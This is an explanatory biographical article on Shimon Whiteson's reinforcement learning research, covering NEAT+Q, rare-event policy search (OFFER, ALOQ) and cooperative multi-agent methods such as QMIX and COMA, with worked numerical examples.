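# Shimon Whiteson: a research career from Texas to Amsterdam, Oxford, Waymo and Google DeepMind

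## Doctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin

Shimon Whiteson is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. He earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, taught at the University of Amsterdam until 2015, then moved to the University of Oxford, where he is a professor and leads the Whiteson Research Lab. He co-founded Latent Logic, which the self-driving car company Waymo bought in December 2019. In spring 2026 he left Waymo to build a multi-agent learning team at Google DeepMind.

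### Reward, value and representation

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it looks for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward it collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A value function estimates the return in advance, either for a state or for an action taken in a state. An agent with good estimates for actions can pick the action with the highest estimate.

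Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up such estimates from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then changes one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target. In one example, a car loses one point for every time step it needs to reach a goal. The agent estimates the value of full throttle at −40, which means about forty more steps. It tries full throttle, loses a point, and its highest estimate for any action in the new state is −30. With γ = 1 the target is −1 − 30 = −31, and with α = 0.1 the estimate becomes 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−31) = −39.1. The target depends on another estimate, which may also be wrong. Methods that learn from successive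 estimates in this way are called temporal-difference methods.

A table of estimates is enough when there are few states, but a real car's position and speed vary continuously, so the agent needs a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights that turns a description of the state into values. A neural network can do this, with inputs for the state and one output per action. After each step, the program adjusts the weights to move the chosen action's output towards the Q-learning target. But someone must first choose the inputs, the number of hidden nodes, the connections and the initial weights. These choices make up the representation, and in the mid-2000s researchers mostly made them by intuition. A bad choice could ruin learning altogether, with estimates drifting ever further from the true values.

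In his thesis, *Adaptive Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Whiteson tried to have the agent do this job. Peter Stone, an Austin computer scientist who works on robot soccer, supervised the thesis and co-wrote the main papers behind it. Stone later listed its central algorithm, NEAT+Q, in his lecture slides under "Adapting Representation", one part of a programme he called "Practical RL".

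### From NEAT to NEAT+Q

The thesis built on NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method from the same university. NEAT was the subject of Stanley's (2004) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, which Risto Miikkulainen supervised. Neuroevolution breeds a population of neural networks. Each network controls the agent for a number of episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and the reward it earns is its fitness. The fittest networks become parents, and their offspring mix the parents' weights and undergo random mutations.

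NEAT evolves the layout of the network, which most such systems leave to the designer. The first generation has no hidden nodes, only links from inputs to outputs. Some mutations split a link by inserting a node, and others link two existing nodes. NEAT gives each new piece of structure a serial number so that it can line up matching parts when it crosses two networks with different layouts. It also sorts the networks into species by similarity and makes them compete mainly within their own species. A new node usually hurts performance at first, and without this protection it would disappear before evolution had found good weights for it.

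Plain NEAT evolves policies directly. The agent takes the action with the highest output, and the outputs need no other meaning. In *Evolutionary Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson and Stone (2006) noticed that a Q-learning network has the same structure, so they could treat the outputs as value estimates. In NEAT+Q, the program draws a network from the population and lets it control the agent for an episode. After every action, it computes the Q-learning target and adjusts the network's weights towards it. The reward still counts towards fitness, and the fittest networks breed at the end of the generation as before, so evolution favours networks that are good at learning.

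The Lamarckian version breeds offspring from the weights their parents had after learning, while the Darwinian version discards the learned changes and uses the parents' initial weights. Learning can still steer evolution in the Darwinian version, because a network only needs to start near a good solution and can learn the rest. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

Whiteson and Stone also changed how they divided episodes among the networks in a generation. An evolutionary method normally gives each network about the same number, even the weak ones, which reduces the reward the agent earns while it learns. Whiteson and Stone instead gave each network one episode and assigned the rest by a softmax rule, which chooses a network with average score S with probability proportional to e^(S/τ). A low τ concentrates the episodes on the networks with the highest average scores.

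### Mountain car and server scheduling

They tested this on two simulated tasks. In mountain car, an underpowered car must back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other, and loses a point per time step until it reaches the top. The task is small, but other researchers had found that hand-designed neural networks often failed at it. Server job scheduling is much larger. A server starts with 100 waiting jobs, receives one more in each of the first 100 time steps, and completes one per step. There are four types of job, each with its own curve relating user satisfaction to waiting time. The scheduler receives 16 counts, one for each combination of four job types and four age bands, and chooses which of these 16 kinds of job to run next.

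To test hand-designed networks, Whiteson and Stone tried 24 configurations of Q-learning, with 0, 4 or 8 hidden nodes and various learning settings. They then tried five sets of starting weights for the best configuration and reported the best set's results over 25 runs. They also ran NEAT and NEAT+Q 25 times each. Each run lasted 100 generations, with 100 networks and 10,000 episodes per generation, for a total of one million episodes.

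Q-learning levelled off early in both tasks, and both evolutionary methods overtook it. NEAT+Q also beat plain NEAT, reaching the same level sooner in mountain car and a higher final level in scheduling. The softmax rule improved results further. With softmax in use, adding Q-learning helped only modestly in scheduling and not at all in mountain car.

To measure the final policies, Whiteson and Stone ran the best network of each last generation for another 1,000 episodes. In mountain car softmax NEAT+Q averaged −52.75. A conventional learner with a hand-designed grid representation averaged −52.02, and both scores are about as good as the task allows. The scheduling scores, where closer to zero is better, spread out more:

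| Scheduler | How it chooses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Integer linear program | Computes the best order for the current queue at every step | −7,819 |
| Softmax NEAT+Q | Learned from states and rewards | −9,723 |
| Generalised cμ rule | Runs the oldest job of the type losing utility fastest | −10,891 |
| Insertion scheduler | Puts each new job at the best place in the existing queue | −13,607 |
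| Random scheduler | Picks at random | −15,502 |

The linear program provides an approximate upper bound on performance. It took 741 times as long to run as NEAT+Q and, like the cμ rule and the insertion scheduler, requires the satisfaction curves and job lengths as input. NEAT+Q had neither, but its performance was still about three quarters of the way from random scheduling to the upper bound.

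Some of NEAT+Q's advantage may have come from searching more networks rather than from evolution itself. A single run bred 100 generations of networks, while Q-learning was tested with 24 manual configurations, and Whiteson and Stone granted that more engineering might have improved Q-learning. But when they started ordinary Q-learning from one of the best networks NEAT+Q had found, and lowered the learning rate quickly, it matched NEAT+Q without any evolution. Q-learning itself was therefore sound but had lacked a good network to start from. The good networks had irregular, partly connected hidden layers that nobody was likely to design by hand.

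In scheduling, champion networks that kept learning at an undiminished rate for 5,000 more episodes quickly lost their skill, but in mountain car they did not. This probably explains why the Lamarckian version, in which weight changes accumulate across generations, did better than the Darwinian one in mountain car and worse in scheduling.

NEAT+Q needed several orders of magnitude more episodes in mountain car than the grid-based learner, because each candidate network had to train long enough for its performance to be judged. Deep learning later made much of this search unnecessary. From about 2013, researchers trained large networks with a fixed layout, whose hidden layers learned useful features from raw inputs such as screen pixels.

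### Choosing inputs and splitting tiles

NEAT+Q still relied on a person to choose the inputs. Choosing too few could deprive the agent of information it needed, while choosing too many made evolution find weights for useless links. *Automatic Feature Selection via Neuroevolution* (Whiteson, Stone and colleagues, 2005) introduced FS-NEAT, or "feature selective" NEAT, in which evolution selects the inputs along with the network's layout and weights. In a simulated car race, FS-NEAT learned faster than regular NEAT and drove better, with smaller networks that used fewer inputs. It still performed well when the selection problem was made harder.

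The thesis's other approach is based on tile coding and does not use evolution. Tile coding divides the space of states into rectangular tiles and stores one weight for each. In the simplest case, the value of a state is the weight of the tile it falls in. With several overlapping grids, it is the sum of the matching weights. Learning is fast with large tiles because each experience updates the estimate for many states at once, but the estimates are less precise because different states share weights. Smaller tiles give more precise estimates but slow learning down. The designer normally fixes the tile size in advance.

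The technical report *Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* (2007) describes a method in which an agent starts with a coarse two-by-two grid of tiles and refines it while learning. For each tile, the agent also keeps provisional weights for the halves that a split along each dimension would produce. It tracks the lowest error so far in each tile, where the error is the gap between the current estimate and its target. After 50 consecutive updates without a new low in the tile being updated, the agent concludes that it can learn no more with the current grid and splits one tile in half.

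A value criterion picks the tile split whose halves differ most in estimated value, while a policy criterion picks the one that would most often change the agent's choice of action. The two can pick different splits. For example, on a stretch of hill where values change steeply but full throttle is always right, the value criterion adds tiles that don't affect the driving.

The policy criterion performed best in the experiments, allowing the agent to reach approximately optimal policies in both mountain car and a navigation task called puddle world. Of 18 fixed tile codings, only six in mountain car and seven in puddle world produced good policies in the time allowed. Some fixed codings produced a decent policy sooner than the adaptive one, and others produced a near-optimal policy sooner, but none did both. A major limitation of the set-up is that the agent was given in advance a model of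 how each action would change the state and what reward would follow, which Q-learning does not need.

### Evolution and temporal differences in Keepaway

NEAT+Q combined evolution with temporal-difference learning. Whiteson also worked with Stone and Matthew Taylor, who was then at Austin too, to find out which does better alone. *Comparing Evolutionary and Temporal Difference Methods in a Reinforcement Learning Domain* (Taylor, Whiteson and Stone, 2006) tested NEAT against Sarsa, a temporal-difference method, and won a best paper award at that year's Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference. Sarsa's update differs from Q-learning's only in that its target uses the next action the agent actually takes rather than the best one available.

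The test was Keepaway, a fragment of simulated robot soccer. Three keepers try to hold the ball on a field 20 metres square while two takers chase it. The keeper with the ball sees 13 distances and angles and either holds the ball or passes to one of two teammates. The team earns reward for as long as it keeps possession. In the standard game both the sensors and the movements are noisy and the starting positions vary. Taylor and colleagues also made a version without sensor noise, and one with no randomness of any kind. Whiteson, Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Critical factors in the empirical performance of temporal difference and evolutionary methods*, gave the average time for which the final policies kept the ball:

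| Version of Keepaway | Sarsa | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5 s | 14.1 s |
| No sensor noise | 17.7 s | 15.7 s |
| Fully deterministic | 35.0 s | 205.0 s |

These are averages over 20 runs of Sarsa but only five of NEAT, which was far slower in the standard game. On average, Sarsa stopped improving after 89 hours of simulated play and NEAT after 840 hours.

Sensor noise hurts Sarsa because its update assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, a condition known as the Markov property. NEAT scores whole policies and does not make this assumption. In 2006 Taylor and colleagues gave a second explanation, that NEAT's best networks usually contained recurrent links, which can serve as a memory of earlier observations. The 2009 article, however, states that none of its networks had such links and that informal trials had shown no benefit from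 them. Memory cannot fully explain NEAT's advantage, because when Whiteson and colleagues added sensor noise to mountain car, NEAT again ended ahead of Sarsa without recurrent links, and its lead grew with the noise.

Randomness generally slows NEAT down. A poor network can score well in one lucky episode, so NEAT has to average each network's score over many. It used 6,000 episodes for each generation of 100 networks in the standard game, but needed only 100 in the deterministic game. Similarly, in mountain car, NEAT needed about 40,000 episodes to catch up with Sarsa when the car started from random positions, and about 2,000 when it started from a fixed one.

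The deterministic version of Keepaway also has no sensor noise, so it should have suited Sarsa too, and the size of NEAT's win surprised the researchers. Without randomness, a given policy plays the same episode every time, so the 205-second result measures how well evolution can fit a single repeatable game, not how well such a team would cope with a different start.

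## Amsterdam years and the European Research Council grant

Whiteson spent the eight years after his doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, first as an assistant and then an associate professor, according to his lab's University of Oxford biography. Undated VU Amsterdam slides titled *Shimon Whiteson* list both reinforcement learning and "autonomous agents and multi-agent systems" as master's subjects he taught.

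Whiteson kept using neuroevolution for a while. His University of Oxford publication list includes a 2009 measurement of the top quark's mass, for which physicists at the CDF particle detector used neuroevolution to select collision events, and a 2011 paper with Rogier Koppejan on evolving controllers for simulated helicopters. But much of his Amsterdam work dropped one of the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning, such as that there is only one reward or one agent.

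### Several objectives, search engines and teams

A delivery robot may have two aims, such as speed and low energy use. The usual shortcut is to give each aim a weight and add up the weighted scores, which turns the task into an ordinary one with a single reward. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2013), Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and colleagues criticized earlier work for rarely explaining when this shortcut fails.

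Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the two aims. If someone can state the weights in advance, an ordinary method will do. If the weights become known only later, the planner needs a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weighting. Here the two extreme policies are enough, because with weights that add up to 1, one of them always scores at least 5, while the balanced policy scores 4. But a user who cares most about the weaker of the two scores would choose the balanced policy, which no choice of weights would select. In 2015 Diederik Roijers, Whiteson and Frans Oliehoek published faster ways to compute these sets when several agents must coordinate. Roijers and Whiteson published the book *Multi-Objective Decision Making* in 2017.

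With Katja Hofmann and Maarten de Rijke, Whiteson applied ideas from reinforcement learning to search engines. A search engine can use clicks to learn how to order its results, but it only gets clicks on results it shows. If it always shows the ranking that looks best so far, it can't learn whether another would be better, but if it experiments, some users get worse results. In a 2013 paper, the three studied how to balance experimenting with showing the best-known ranking. In another paper that year, they examined interleaved comparison, in which the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list and counts which method's results attract more clicks.

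Whiteson's third line of research, with Oliehoek, Matthijs Spaan and Christopher Amato, was planning for teams. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, several agents share one reward but each sees only its own observations. A planner can work out their policies together beforehand, but each agent must then act alone. The number of possible plans grows extremely fast. An agent with three actions and two possible observations can have 15 observation histories over four steps, so it has 3¹⁵ possible policies, about 14 million. Two such agents have about 200 trillion pairs of policies. In a 2013 paper, Oliehoek and colleagues sped up the search for an optimal plan by grouping histories that the agents can safely treat alike and expanding only the most promising partial plans.

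### TERESA

Whiteson also coordinated TERESA (Telepresence Reinforcement-learning Social Agent), a project to build a robot that lets a person join a social gathering remotely. It ran from December 2013 to November 2016 and cost €3.89 million, according to the data sheet *TERESA* on Fabio Disconzi's website of EU project data. The EU paid €3 million of this. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists the University of Amsterdam as coordinator, with €652,139, and Oxford as a partner, with €109,618. Whiteson was still coordinating the project when he gave Richard Bright the interview *On TERESA*, after his move to Oxford.

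A telepresence robot is a screen, camera and microphone on wheels, which a remote visitor steers over the internet. Steering politely through a group while holding a conversation is hard, so TERESA automated the steering. The robot drove to whomever the visitor picked, kept a suitable distance and adjusted the height and angle of its screen. The researchers trained its control programs on demonstrations in which people steered the robot by hand. This method is called imitation learning, because the program learns a policy from recorded examples of behaviour instead of from a reward. Shiarlis, Messias and colleagues (2015), in *TERESA*, described two of the main difficulties as recognising social behaviour and defining the robot's social norms.

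The team tested the robot with dozens of elderly people at a day centre in France. Whiteson told Bright that they had found it fun. He also said that one researcher had taken a few hours to code a feature that matched the robot's head height to that of the person it faced, and that this already got 80% of the way to a natural impression. The remaining 20% took a massive amount of work. In Robohub's *TERESA project adds a vital component to human-robot interaction* (2017), he called the robot a proof of concept and wrote that such systems could improve remote conversation, but gave no measurements of how much.

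### A grant for rare events

In December 2014 the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, announced its latest Starting Grants, for researchers two to seven years past their doctorate. Whiteson, who was close to the upper limit, won one for his project "Coevolutionary Policy Search", or CoPS. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants* (2014) reports 328 winners out of 3,273 applicants, about one in ten, with around 50 more grants to follow. The ERC's list of winners, *ERC Starting Grants 2014 Results* (2014), lists his host as the University of Amsterdam, where he worked when he applied.

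He took the grant with him to Oxford, where the project began on 1 October 2015. Disconzi's data sheet, *Coevolutionary Policy Search*, draws on CORDIS data and gives an EU contribution of €1,480,632, which covered the whole cost, and an end date of 30 September 2021. The official final report covers the period up to the same day. Up2Europe's *Coevolutionary Policy Search* gives an end date of September 2020, after the five years that a Starting Grant normally lasts, so the project was probably extended by a year.

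Whiteson's proposal, which appears in CORDIS's *Optimising decision-theoretic planning for autonomous agents*, started from the difficulty of measuring how good a policy is. He had met this problem in Keepaway, where randomness slowed NEAT down. He argued that many trials are wasted because nothing happens in them that distinguishes good policies from bad ones. In a simulator, a program could find the events that do and make them happen more often. The name CoPS comes from evolutionary computation, where two populations can evolve together, each serving as the other's test. In CoPS, policies would improve while the test conditions adapted to them.

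For example, suppose policy A normally returns 10, but returns −10,000 in an event that has probability 0.001. Its expected return is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01. Policy B always returns 5, so it is better. If each policy is tested in 100 random trials, the chance that the event never occurs is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A then averages 10 and looks twice as good as B. If the event occurs once, A averages −90.1, which is far too low. The estimate is right on average over many such tests, but no single test gives a figure close to −0.01.

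In a simulator, the experimenter can make the event happen in half of the trials and correct for this by weighting each result by its true probability divided by the probability used in the test. An event trial counts 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 times, so it contributes −20. A normal trial counts 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 times and contributes 19.98. With 50 trials of each kind, the average is −0.01, exactly the true value. If chance decides how many trials of each kind occur, the standard error for 100 trials is about 2, compared with about 32 for random testing, which would need around 25,000 trials to be as precise. Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling, and it is much older than the grant.

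The correction depends on knowing the true probability. If the event were half as likely, A and B would be about equally good, and if it were rarer still, A would be better. Running more simulated trials cannot reveal an error in the assumed probability.

### OFFER

In the example, the experimenter already knew which event mattered and how often to produce it. Usually nobody knows these things beforehand, and they change as the policy improves. OFFER (off-environment reinforcement learning), introduced by Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), finds both automatically. It is a policy gradient method, which improves a policy in small steps toward higher expected return. It needs a simulator with adjustable environment variables, which are conditions such as wind or friction that vary by chance in the real world.

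OFFER alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the distribution from which it samples conditions. It first samples conditions, runs an episode and estimates how to change the policy. It multiplies this estimate by the true probability of what happened divided by its probability under the sampling distribution, then updates the policy. Next, it adjusts the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of these weighted estimates. Events with large effects cause much of the variance when they are seldom sampled, so OFFER learns to sample them more often. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) had also sampled rare events more often, but their method needed someone to specify the events first.

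Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a version of mountain car, the task from Whiteson's thesis work. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted to the right and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. If both kinds of episode last about equally long, the rare kind accounts for roughly 90% of the expected penalty. An ordinary policy gradient method got better at normal episodes, but its overall score hardly improved. OFFER learned to sample the rare episodes about 80% of the time when the policy could tell the two kinds apart, and about 90% when it could not. In both cases it did far better overall than the ordinary method. OFFER learned the normal episodes more slowly when the policy could tell the two kinds apart, but this mattered little because those episodes hardly affected the total. When the policy could not, OFFER soon caught up on normal episodes, because what it learned in one kind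 of episode also applied to the other.

The third test was a harder version of the mountain car task with four adjustable conditions. In the fourth, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, usually with plenty of room but occasionally close to a wall. OFFER found a policy that stayed clear of the wall, while the ordinary method failed to solve the task.

Ciosek and Whiteson also proved that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes that the search stays within a well-behaved region around that policy, so it does not guarantee that OFFER will find a good region.

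### ALOQ

Policy gradient methods need many episodes, which is a problem when each simulation is slow. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, presented ALOQ for this case. ALOQ fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the return of any policy under any conditions and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It then repeats these steps:

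1. For each candidate policy, it averages the predicted returns over the possible conditions, according to their true probabilities. This gives a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. Bayesian optimisation picks the policy with the highest μ + κσ, where a larger κ favours policies about which little is known.
2. Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating averages from few samples, picks the conditions whose simulation would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return.
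3. It simulates this policy under these conditions and updates the model. It also runs a second simulation of the policy that now looks best, to check that its high estimate was not a fluke.

A collision lowers the return so much more than a near miss does that a standard Gaussian process fits the returns badly, so ALOQ also stretches and compresses the scales on which it measures policies and conditions. Williams, Santner and Notz had similarly alternated between choosing policies and conditions in 2000, but their method takes much more computation and handles only a fixed list of conditions.

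Paul and colleagues first tried ALOQ on a simulated arm with three joints. In one task the arm might be near a wall, and in another some settings of the first joint carried a 5% risk of breaking it. ALOQ learned to avoid both dangers while getting close to the target. Two policy gradient methods, Reinforce and TRPO, solved both tasks without the dangers, but with them they were still stuck on poor policies after 10,000 simulations. In the wall task, a version of ALOQ that drew its conditions at random also beat the methods not based on ALOQ by a wide margin. Much of ALOQ's advantage in that task must therefore have come from modelling policy and conditions together, and choosing the conditions made learning faster.

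In a third arm task, the program set the force on each joint without knowing the friction, and too much force could break a joint. Paul and colleagues estimated the likely friction values from trial runs and compared three policies on 1,000 values drawn from that estimate:

| Policy | Average cost | Trials costing 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 0.2% |
| ALOQ with randomly drawn conditions | 25.95 | 5.5% |
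| Best policy for the single most likely friction | 28.76 | 4.2% |

ALOQ's average cost was 31% lower than that of the policy built for the most likely friction. ALOQ had fewer of the lowest-cost trials, 61.3% against 67.1%, but avoided nearly all the high-cost ones. The test values came from the same estimate that ALOQ had trained on, so the result does not show how ALOQ would perform if the estimate were wrong.

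The last task used a six-legged robot, or hexapod, that had to cross a finish line quickly. Each of its two front and two back legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing. Most of the 81 possible configurations were rare, but at least one leg was damaged 48% of the time. ALOQ chose from an archive of walking policies that Cully and colleagues had published in 2015, and found one with a much higher expected reward than the version with random conditions did. Paul and colleagues then ran ALOQ's best policy on a real hexapod, with damage limited to the two rear legs, and reported that it walked well. A robot with this policy would lose some speed while intact, but would be less likely to fail just after being damaged, before it could adapt.

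OFFER and ALOQ suit different problems. ALOQ needs few simulations, but its computing time grows with the cube of their number. Ciosek and Whiteson considered policy gradients the better choice for policies with many parameters. Paul and colleagues objected that OFFER's weights become unstable unless the adjustable conditions affect only the start of an episode. The weights for successive steps are multiplied together, so small differences can build up into a very large or very small product. Both methods maximise average return, so they avoid disasters only to the extent that disasters lower that average.

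### What the grant produced

The proposal promised methods that would find revealing events automatically and make planning much more efficient. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Coevolutionary Policy Search*, presents OFFER, ALOQ and a successor to ALOQ as its response to these goals. The successor chooses the conditions so that the next policy gradient step improves the policy as much as possible. The report also describes expected policy gradients, which average over all the actions a policy might have taken, whereas the standard method uses only the action taken. Averaging makes the gradient estimates less noisy and could speed up both halves of OFFER.

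Most of the evidence for the rare-event methods comes from small simulated tasks, and the hexapod was the only physical test. Ciosek and Whiteson had planned to try OFFER on the helicopter task from Whiteson's Amsterdam work, where unusual winds can cause a crash, but the final report mentions no such test. The proposal also promised insight into what makes decision problems hard. The report lists this as an achievement in almost the same words, but none of the four advances at its end is such an insight.

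The fourth item on that list is cooperative multi-agent learning, which the proposal had not mentioned. The report calls it a natural extension because coevolution already involves more than one learner. The connection is loose, since in CoPS the second learner was to choose test conditions for the first, whereas the new methods train teams of agents that share a reward.

The project's publication list on CORDIS has 42 entries, including a few duplicates. Only five are about the rare-event methods, and three of those are versions of the ALOQ paper. Eight have "multi-agent" in the title, including the papers on QMIX and COMA, two widely used methods for training teams of agents. Most of the rest cover other reinforcement learning topics, such as agents that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. The earliest multi-agent paper on the list, about agents that learn to communicate, dates from 2016,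 a year before the OFFER paper.

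## Oxford and cooperative multi-agent learning

Whiteson joined Oxford's Department of Computer Science in 2015 as an associate professor and later became a full professor. He is also a fellow of St Catherine's College, which calls him "our Fellow in Computer Science" in *Catz Fellow Featured in #OxfordAI Campaign*. His group, WhiRL, works mainly on imitation learning and on deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks store the policies and value functions. The Whiteson Research Lab biography names robotics and video games as applications and lists a Google Faculty Research Award in 2017 and a JPMorgan Faculty Award in 2019.

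Several lab members later joined large AI companies. Tim Rocktäschel was a postdoctoral researcher in the lab and then a manager at Meta AI. According to TWIML, he now leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team and is a professor at University College London. Jakob Foerster, who led much of the lab's early multi-agent work, was at Facebook AI Research by 2020 and later returned to Oxford, to a lab called FLAIR. Gregory Farquhar, who co-wrote many of the same papers, went to Google DeepMind.

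### One reward for the whole team

The lab's best-known work continues Whiteson's Amsterdam research on problems in which several agents share one reward but each sees only its own observations. There he had studied planning, where the planner knows the rules of the task, but at Oxford the agents had to learn from experience.

If five soldiers in a video game each have ten possible actions, a single learner controlling all five would have to compare 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations at every step, and would need to see everything the soldiers see. If each soldier learns separately, its task keeps changing because the other four are learning too. It is also hard to tell who earned the shared reward, because a soldier that stood idle gets as much as the teammates who won the battle. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

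Training often takes place in a simulator, which gives the learning program information about the whole battlefield that the agents will not have later. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this extra information during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. WhiRL's two main methods of this kind are QMIX and COMA.

### QMIX

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, extended Q-learning to teams. QMIX trains its networks as follows:

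1. Each agent has a network that takes in its current observation and last action, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs a value for each action the agent could take.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the whole team's return.
3. Further small networks read the full state of the game and set the mixing network's weights. They output absolute values, so these weights are never negative.
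4. The program computes a Q-learning target from the shared reward and adjusts all the networks together to bring Q_tot closer to it.

The mixing weights are never negative, so the team value cannot fall when one agent's value rises. In symbols, ∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

This condition allows each agent to choose alone. In any joint action, meaning one action for each agent, replacing one agent's action with the one its own network values most never lowers the team value. Repeating this for every agent leads to the joint action made up of each agent's highest-valued action, so no other joint action has a higher team value. After training, the agents can choose their actions without the mixing network or the full state.

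Training also takes less computation, because the Q-learning target contains a maximum over joint actions. With five agents and ten actions each, the program can find this maximum by comparing 50 individual values instead of 100,000 combinations.

An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds up the agents' individual values. This also lets each agent choose its action alone, but it can represent fewer tasks than QMIX. Rashid and colleagues showed the difference in a two-agent game. Agent 1 first picks one of two payoff tables, and then both agents choose an action. In the first table, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. In the second, it gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. In a sum, agent 2's switch to B must add the same amount whatever agent 1 does, but in the second table it adds 7 if agent 1 chooses B and 1 if not. VDN valued the best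 outcome at 6.51, so it picked the first table and got 7. QMIX valued it correctly at 8.00 and got 8.

They then tested the methods on six battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. Agents that learned separately never won consistently. VDN won most battles on two maps where all units were of the same type, but on the two largest maps with mixed units it did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy. QMIX did best overall, and its lead was largest on those mixed maps, where its close-combat units learned to block the enemy's close-combat units while its long-range units fired from a safe distance.

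### A table QMIX cannot represent

QMIX's condition rules out tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Suppose two agents choose simultaneously, and the team receives these payoffs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 6 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Between A and B, agent 1 should choose whichever action agent 2 plays. But QMIX gives agent 1 a single value for each action, so it must rate the action with the higher value at least as good as the other, whatever agent 2 plays.

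QMIX therefore has to approximate. Suppose it minimises the squared error, weighting all nine outcomes equally. To rank A, A first with the least error, it must value that outcome at 6 and the other eight at −6. Each of those eight is off by 6, for a total squared error of 8 × 36 = 288. It can get a lower total, 259.2, by valuing all five outcomes that involve A at −8.4 and the other four at 0. The agents then avoid A and earn 0 instead of 6.

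*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) described this failure using a table with 8 in place of 6, but the example doesn't quite work. The approximation given in the paper has a squared error of 400, while valuing A, A at 8 and everything else at −6 has a squared error of only 288 and leads to the right choice. The table with 6 does show the failure.

Their solution makes errors on less promising joint actions count for less by multiplying each squared error by a weight, which is 1 for the best joint action and a smaller number α for all others. With α = 0.1, the approximation that ranks A, A first has an error of 28.8, while the one that ranks other actions above A has an error of 212.5. Every approximation that ranks another outcome first has an error above 28.8. Rashid and colleagues proved that a suitable α always exists in an idealised setting where the program can consider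 every joint action in every state.

In practice the best joint action is unknown, so Weighted QMIX trains a second team-value network, without the restriction on its weights, and uses it to compute the targets. One version gives a joint action full weight whenever QMIX's estimate for it is below the target, because the action may be better than estimated.

Weighted QMIX solved a hunting task for eight agents in which any agent that tried to catch prey alone cost the team 2 points. Ordinary QMIX never learned to earn a positive score on this task. Weighted QMIX also performed better than ordinary QMIX on several StarCraft maps when the agents explored more. But on a hard map called corridor, only ordinary QMIX with extra exploration won any battles at first. Weighted QMIX did well there only after a change to its second network.

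### COMA and LOLA

A year before QMIX, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, had approached credit assignment with a policy gradient method, COMA. Each agent's policy uses only its own observations. During training there is also a critic, a network that sees the full state s and estimates the return Q(s, u) of a joint action u. To judge what agent a did, the program compares this estimate with an average over everything the agent might have done instead, while its teammates' actions u⁻ᵃ stay the same:

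Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ᵃ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′ᵃ))

The sum over agent a's possible actions u′ᵃ is the counterfactual baseline. In it, πᵃ(u′ᵃ | τᵃ) is the probability that the agent picks u′ᵃ, given its history τᵃ of observations and actions.

For example, suppose a soldier fires with probability 0.75 and retreats with probability 0.25. Given its teammates' actions, the critic estimates a return of 10 for firing and 2 for retreating. The baseline is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so firing has an advantage of 2 and retreating has an advantage of −6, and the update makes firing more likely. If the estimated return were 10 for both actions, both advantages would be 0, and the soldier would get no credit for a victory that did not depend on its choice.

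The baseline does not depend on the action the agent took, so it makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. It also requires little computation, because the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of the agent's own actions. One pass through the network therefore provides every value the formula needs.

On four StarCraft maps, COMA won an average of 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of its battles. A version that also had a central critic but used an ordinary baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%, so the counterfactual baseline helped on every map. A hand-written rule did better than both on the last map, winning 63%. COMA also has to learn from fresh experience, whereas QMIX can reuse old experience. QMIX later learned faster and performed better than COMA on the larger set of StarCraft tests in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent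 Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020).

LOLA, by contrast, is for agents with separate interests. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had each agent account for how its policy would affect the other's next learning step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners defected. LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *LOQA* (2024) describes later attempts to fix this.

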